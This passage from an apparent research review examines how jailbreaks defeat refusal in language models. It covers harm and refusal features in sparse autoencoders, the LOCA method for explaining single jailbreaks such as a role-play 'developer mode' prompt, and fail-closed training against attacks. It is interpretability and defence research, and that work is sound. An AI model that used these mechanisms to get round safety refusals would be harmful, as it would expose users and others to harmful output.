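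*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a model can stop refusing requests while still representing them as harmful. When the attacker wrote an agreeable opening for the model's answer, a linear probe still gave harm scores between 0.91 and 0.98 to requests the model no longer refused. Adding the harm direction during the first half of the answer brought refusal back to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it only in the second half, at twice the strength, brought refusal back to only 6%.

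### Harm and refusal features

A single direction may mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by learning to rebuild each activation from a small number of features taken from a very large set. In symbols,

f = φ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where x is the activation, f lists the strength of each feature, x̂ is the rebuilt activation and φ is a non-linear function. Training rewards an accurate x̂ and a list f in which most entries are zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, one public autoencoder has eight times as many features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

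Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for features that affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They called a feature a refusal feature if it mattered across all seven categories of harm they tested, and a harm feature if it mattered only for some. Suppressing the harm features reduced refusal-feature activity by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. Recognizing harm therefore seems to help trigger refusal in these models.

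They then compared harmful prompts that had been reworded to look harmless with openly harmful versions of the same prompts. The figures show how much less active the features were in the disguised version:

| Model | Outcome of the disguised prompt | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
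| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

Successful jailbreaks lowered the refusal features in both models, but they clearly lowered the harm features only in Gemma. The same attacks may therefore interfere with recognition of harm in one model and mostly bypass it in another.

The difference could also come from how Yeo and colleagues sorted the features. They considered only features close to the refusal direction, so a harm feature that points elsewhere would not appear in either group. Most of the large drop in Gemma's harm features occurred at the final chat tokens, which suggests that some of these features may influence refusal directly.

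### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If mechanisms vary between attacks and requests, an average over thousands of prompts may not describe any one mechanism well. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, which explains one successful jailbreak at a time. It searches for the smallest set of interpretable changes to the activations that makes the model refuse again.

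LOCA starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers:

1. It runs both prompts and records the activations at one layer, along with the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer.
2. It pairs up the tokens of the two prompts. Because the jailbreak is usually longer, LOCA repeats tokens from the plain request until the lengths match.
3. For every token in the jailbreak and every feature in a sparse autoencoder, it estimates the effect of giving that feature the value it has in the plain request.
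4. It makes the change that should bring the first-token probabilities closest to those for the plain request.
5. It recalculates all the estimates, because one change can alter the effect of the next, and repeats the process up to 20 times.

The estimate in the third step is

predicted change in D = (∇D·v) × ((h₀ − h₁)·v).

D measures the difference between the two sets of first-token probabilities, v is the feature's direction, and h₀ and h₁ are the activations for the plain request and the jailbreak. The first factor is how sensitive D is to movement along v, and the second is how far the jailbreak's activation has to move along v.

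Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four models. The number of changes needed was lower in later layers, and the figures below are for the layers at which refusal generally returned:

| Model | Layer | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 9 |

Two earlier methods, including the one by Yeo and colleagues, generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. They were at a disadvantage because Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them from their original purpose of finding features that matter for refusal in general. LOCA did better because it chose specific tokens and recalculated after every change. It took about 7 seconds per jailbreak, compared with 2 for the others.

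In one example, a role-play prompt told Llama 3.1 8B that it was in a special developer mode. At layer 11, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code was enough to restore refusal. The prompt may therefore have both hidden the harm and made the request look like ordinary programming.

The explanation at layer 3 was less clear. It needed five changes, and the model refused after the last one, even though that change strengthened a feature that normally responds to harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature. They also found that pairing tokens at random worked about as well as their own scheme, so the particular pairs may not mean much.

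LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the answer's first token matches the refusal's, which is only a rough test. In about 10% of the Llama pairs, the jailbroken answer already began with the same word as the refusal, so LOCA cannot explain those cases. For 50 jailbreaks, Kumar and Ahuja also used a classifier to judge the full answers, and LOCA still did better than the earlier methods.

A set of changes that restores refusal may not be the reason the jailbreak worked, because another set might restore it too. Applying LOCA to many attacks and comparing the features it selects would test more directly whether the attacks share mechanisms.

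### Training several routes to refusal

If jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one refusal signal, a model with several independent signals should be harder to jailbreak. Coalson and Hong tested this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. "Fail-closed" is an engineering term for a system that blocks access when part of it fails.

Their training repeats three steps. It finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, removes that direction together with all earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without them. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the removal is

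h′ = h − QQᵀh.

The model has to learn a new way to produce refusals in each of ten rounds. Training on harmless requests keeps its other answers close to the original model's.

Coalson and Hong ran six attacks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over models and attacks, the models gave harmful answers to about 28% of requests before the training and 1.6% afterwards. With four other training methods, the average was between 2.1% and 11.1%. The best of these methods, which trains models to resist harmful disturbances to their activations, did not have a significantly higher attack success rate than this training. It does not deliberately build separate routes, so a low attack success rate alone is weak evidence that redundancy causes the improvement.

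A more informative comparison used the same training but removed only the newest direction in each round, which let the model keep relying on older ones. On Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often against this version as against the fully trained model. On Llama 3 8B, removing each version's ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1% in the fully trained model and from 0% to 97% in the comparison version.

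The attacks also did not shut down all of the new directions. Optimised strings lowered each of the first five by 10% to 15%. Two other attacks lowered the first two by more than half but the next three by only 25% to 45%. The last five were hardly active on any harmful prompt, so the model may also refuse in ways that a linear direction does not capture.

The results support the idea that suppressing a shared signal causes many failures, but one attack, which scrambles word order, was an exception. It still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B, down from 82%. Extra routes to refusal may help less when the model doesn't detect the harm. However, the best competing method reduced this attack's success rate to zero, so the model can evidently learn to resist it.

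Chua and colleagues tried to repair the link between recognition and refusal instead. They trained models so that harmful content in the prompt and in the answer activates both signals. Average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its original level on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Like the fail-closed results, this shows that a defence based on the theory works, but it is only indirect evidence about why the original attacks succeeded.

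### Limits of the internal evidence

An edit can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. For example, when Ball and colleagues applied a random vector to Qwen 14B, the success of one persona attack fell to 30%, partly because the model produced broken fragments instead of answers. The effects of an edit can also change abruptly between layers. In one of Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play tests, the same kind of edit raised refusal of harmless requests by 1.2 percentage points at one layer of Llama 3.1 and by 65.5 points at the next.

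LOCA reduces this risk by copying values from a real prompt, but the combination of copied and original values may still never occur naturally.

Researchers also make many choices before they measure anything. For example, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) selects each model's refusal direction from 112 candidates, one for each combination of 16 layers and 7 token positions. Its title suggests that models with the same training can have different weaknesses, so a mechanism found in one model may not explain failures in another, even if both were trained the same way.

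Most of the models in these experiments have between 2 and 14 billion parameters and are much weaker than current frontier models. Chua and colleagues extended their work to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but those are also from 2024. Newer models often reason before they answer, which gives them more chances to recognise harm but also adds points where refusal could fail. Outside researchers usually cannot examine the activations of the strongest closed models.

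The studies also cover different attacks. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and another simple encoding, while most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, largely from expert testers, use ciphers. There is therefore the least evidence of a shared mechanism for encoded attacks, which experts often use on deployed systems.

### One complexity score for several mechanisms

If attacks work in different ways, added complexity could help some and hurt others. Suppose it hides the harm better in encoding attacks, raising their success rate from 10% to 30%, but distracts the model from the persona in persona attacks, lowering their success rate from 40% to 30%. In a dataset with equal numbers of both, complexity would appear to raise success by 5 percentage points. The apparent effect would be 14 points if 80% of the attacks used encoding, and −4 points if only 20% did.

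These averages don't describe either kind of attack, and a dataset with a different mixture of attacks would produce different averages even if the models had not changed. Different mixtures could partly explain why the two large studies of conversations disagree, although neither study recorded the mechanism of each attack.

Reporting results separately for each class of attack would help show whether different attacks break refusal in the same way. Maple and colleagues sort single-prompt attacks into 17 types, assigning each attack to one type by its main mechanism. But the types are based on how an attack is supposed to work, so two attacks of the same type could affect the harm and refusal signals differently. On open-weight models, researchers could measure both signals for each attack and test whether complexity weakens recognition of harm, the step from recognition to refusal, or neither.
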